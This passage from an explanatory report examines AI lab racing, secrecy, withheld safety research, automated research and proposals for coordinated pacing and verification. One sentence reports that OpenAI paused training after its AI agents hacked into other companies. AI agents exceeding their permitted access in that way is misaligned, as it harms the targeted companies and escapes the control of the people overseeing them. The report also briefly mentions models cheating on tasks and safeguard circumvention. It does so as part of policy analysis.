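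Companies can also respond to each other over time, which models of a one-off race leave out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can agree to advance only at speed *g*, and each can threaten to race if the other cheats.

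The threat works less well if the firms can hide their newest models. A firm that hides its progress for time *L* can build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival notices. If the agreed pace *g* is half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheating firm would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms won't hold back at all if the danger is low, and can keep to the slow pace despite long delays in detection if the danger is very high. At moderate levels of danger, the agreement lasts only if the delay is short enough. Their *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that poor monitoring can also turn the decision to stop into a war of attrition, in which each firm carries on hoping the other will give up first.

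*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers what would happen if labs published their methods. It models the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule holding all three to the best common pace would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would choose that slower pace without a rule, because none could get ahead by speeding up and each would bear all the danger that its research added.

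Gan takes the 75% figure as an input from a published scenario and doesn't present it as an estimate. He also notes that real labs delay publication and withhold some findings, and that foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

Gan and Armstrong reach opposite conclusions about closely matched labs. In Armstrong's race, a tie is the worst case because either team can still win by taking fewer precautions. In Gan's ideal case, nobody can pull ahead, so nobody gains by rushing. Real labs could publish all their methods and still compete on cluster size, data quality and launch speed, so publication would remove only part of the incentive to race.

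### Does a protected lead buy time for safety?

Situational Awareness argues that a lead of one or two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Aschenbrenner regards security as a commons problem. A lab that accepts stricter security loses ground to its American competitors, while much of the benefit goes to the whole country, so each lab does too little to protect its secrets.

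Secrecy can also give outsiders time to prepare defenses against misuse. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, suggest using the months before a model's release this way. Cybersecurity firms, for example, could use the unreleased model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a model as capable.

However, a lead makes AI safer only if the lab uses it to work on safety. The team in Armstrong's model does so automatically because it wants only to win safely, but a real lab might use the time to earn more money. A national lead also doesn't stop American labs from racing each other, and the best three appear to have been within weeks of each other in early 2026. OpenAI did pause some training after its agents hacked into other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but that accident prompted the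 pause, and a lead may have had nothing to do with it.

Critics of secrecy worry that it hides risks from the public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate openly. Delaney and Acharya point out that policymakers and outside auditors can't examine dangers in a model they don't know about. Secrecy also makes labs repeat each other's work, and it could give a great deal of power to whichever company gets furthest ahead.

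The two sides are partly talking about different secrets. A lab could tell regulators how capable and dangerous its newest model is without explaining how it trained the model. Safety techniques are harder to separate from capability secrets, because some of them also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and made ChatGPT possible.

### Safety research that stays inside

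Labs keep at least some of their safety research internal. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical problems such as abuse and bioweapons, and that most of their work went unpublished. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution.

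Other accounts are more favourable. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the company published most of its research on extreme risks, though he thought he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Two Anthropic researchers said the company was generally willing to publish safety work, even at some commercial cost, but that writing it up took time. This handful of people's impressions shows that labs hold some work back, but not how much of that work would matter to others.

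Much of the withheld research may be too minor to justify a paper. Some of it, such as instructions for getting around a released model's safeguards, would help attackers. The same post also suggests commercial motives. A technique that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes the product better, so a lab may want to keep it secret. A lab may also hide a safety technique that it considers too expensive to use, since outsiders could ask why it isn't using it.

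The car industry provides better evidence of such motives. In 2025 Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work on self-driving cars about why companies rarely share crash data. Interviewees described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called data "the new gold". If AI customers begin to choose models mainly for their safety, labs will have more reason to withhold what they know about safety.

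Withholding safety research harms outsiders in a way that withholding a training method doesn't. A competitor may release a model with a fault that another lab already knows how to fix. Academics may also neglect an important problem because they assume the labs are working on it.

### When AI systems do the research

A lab whose AI speeds up research has a reason not to sell it, because its competitors would buy it too. Delaney and Acharya reported in August 2025 that Google engineers used an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data, and that AI generated over 25% of Google's new code. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research speed, since much code is routine and the hard part of research may be choosing the experiment. But lab staff now take automation seriously enough that more than a thousand signed a letter about "automated AI development" in July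 2026.

Automation affects both how long a secret lasts and how much a lab can do with it in that time. In the same example, a method that 200 people know has a half-life of 2.8 months. Suppose the leader alone has AI that does most of the work, so that only 20 people need to know the method, and that this AI makes research four times as fast. The half-life then rises to 6.9 months, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 28 months without the AI.

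If rivals get similar AI, they find the method in three months on average instead of a year, and the secret's half-life falls to two months. The secret then lasts less time than it did before automation, even though far fewer people know it. But two months of faster research equal eight months at the old speed, so a short lead in time could still be a large lead in capability.

These speeds are hypothetical, and a limited supply of chips may keep the real ones lower. An AI researcher can propose hundreds of experiments in a day, but the lab needs chips to run them. Labs with similar models and the same published papers may also discover the same ideas independently more often.

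Having fewer staff does not guarantee that a lab's secrets are safer. An AI trained on internal research may be able to explain many methods, so anyone who gains access to it could learn more than a single departing employee knows. Delaney and Acharya mention that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Labs also have commercial reasons to release a strong model. A lab that keeps it private gives up revenue that would pay for the next one, and a competitor may launch something similar anyway.

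### What would cooperation reveal?

Rival labs share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they set up in 2023. In March 2025, members including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover techniques for keeping an AI under control, and it is unclear how binding the agreement is. A lab can warn others about an attack without revealing its training methods, but reporting a new capability gives away more because competitors learn what is possible.

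To slow down together, labs would have to disclose much more. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which later passed 1,300 signatures. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't ask for a stop or a pause. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the same labs had championed openness days earlier. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the aim and said AI development may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it.

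A lab that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors, so any agreement to slow down needs a way to verify that every lab has done so, as Fortune (2026) reports. Proposals differ in what labs would have to show and to whom.

| Arrangement | What a lab would have to reveal | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-sharing through the Forum | Attacks, weaknesses and some new capabilities, to other members | Training methods |
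| A pause when a model fails a safety test | That a model failed and what danger it poses, to other labs | How the lab built the model |
| Evaluators who work inside the lab | The capability of unreleased models, first to the evaluators and then to rivals in some form | Training methods, if the evaluators don't leak them |
| A limit on compute for research | How the lab divides its compute, to an inspector | What the research finds |
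| Immediate publication of all findings | The methods themselves, to everyone | Weights and customers' data |

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes the second arrangement. A developer whose model shows dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and other developers would learn of the result and pause related work too. A lab that was far ahead would therefore have to tell its competitors that it had reached a new capability.

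Fudenberg and Koh suggest inside evaluators as the remedy for hidden progress. In their model, rivals as well as evaluators must learn what a lab has built, or the rivals can't react when a lab speeds up. Rivals don't need to know how the lab built it. But an evaluator who works with several labs may learn methods from all of them, and would be a tempting target for spies.

Anthropic called for binding audits of frontier models in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, committing to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it won't slow the race, though he thinks its audits could reduce risk in other ways.

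*The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader, in return, shares other discoveries it had kept secret. Nuclear powers made a similar offer when they promised other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI version would be hard to design because the same training method can improve both a model's medical advice and its hacking.

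Some critics of sharing and pacing agreements, cited by Fudenberg and Koh, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Competition law is also an obstacle, because labs that agree to slow down are agreeing not to compete on speed. The labs would probably need a government's permission, and the government would then have to decide how much of what it learned about their progress to disclose.
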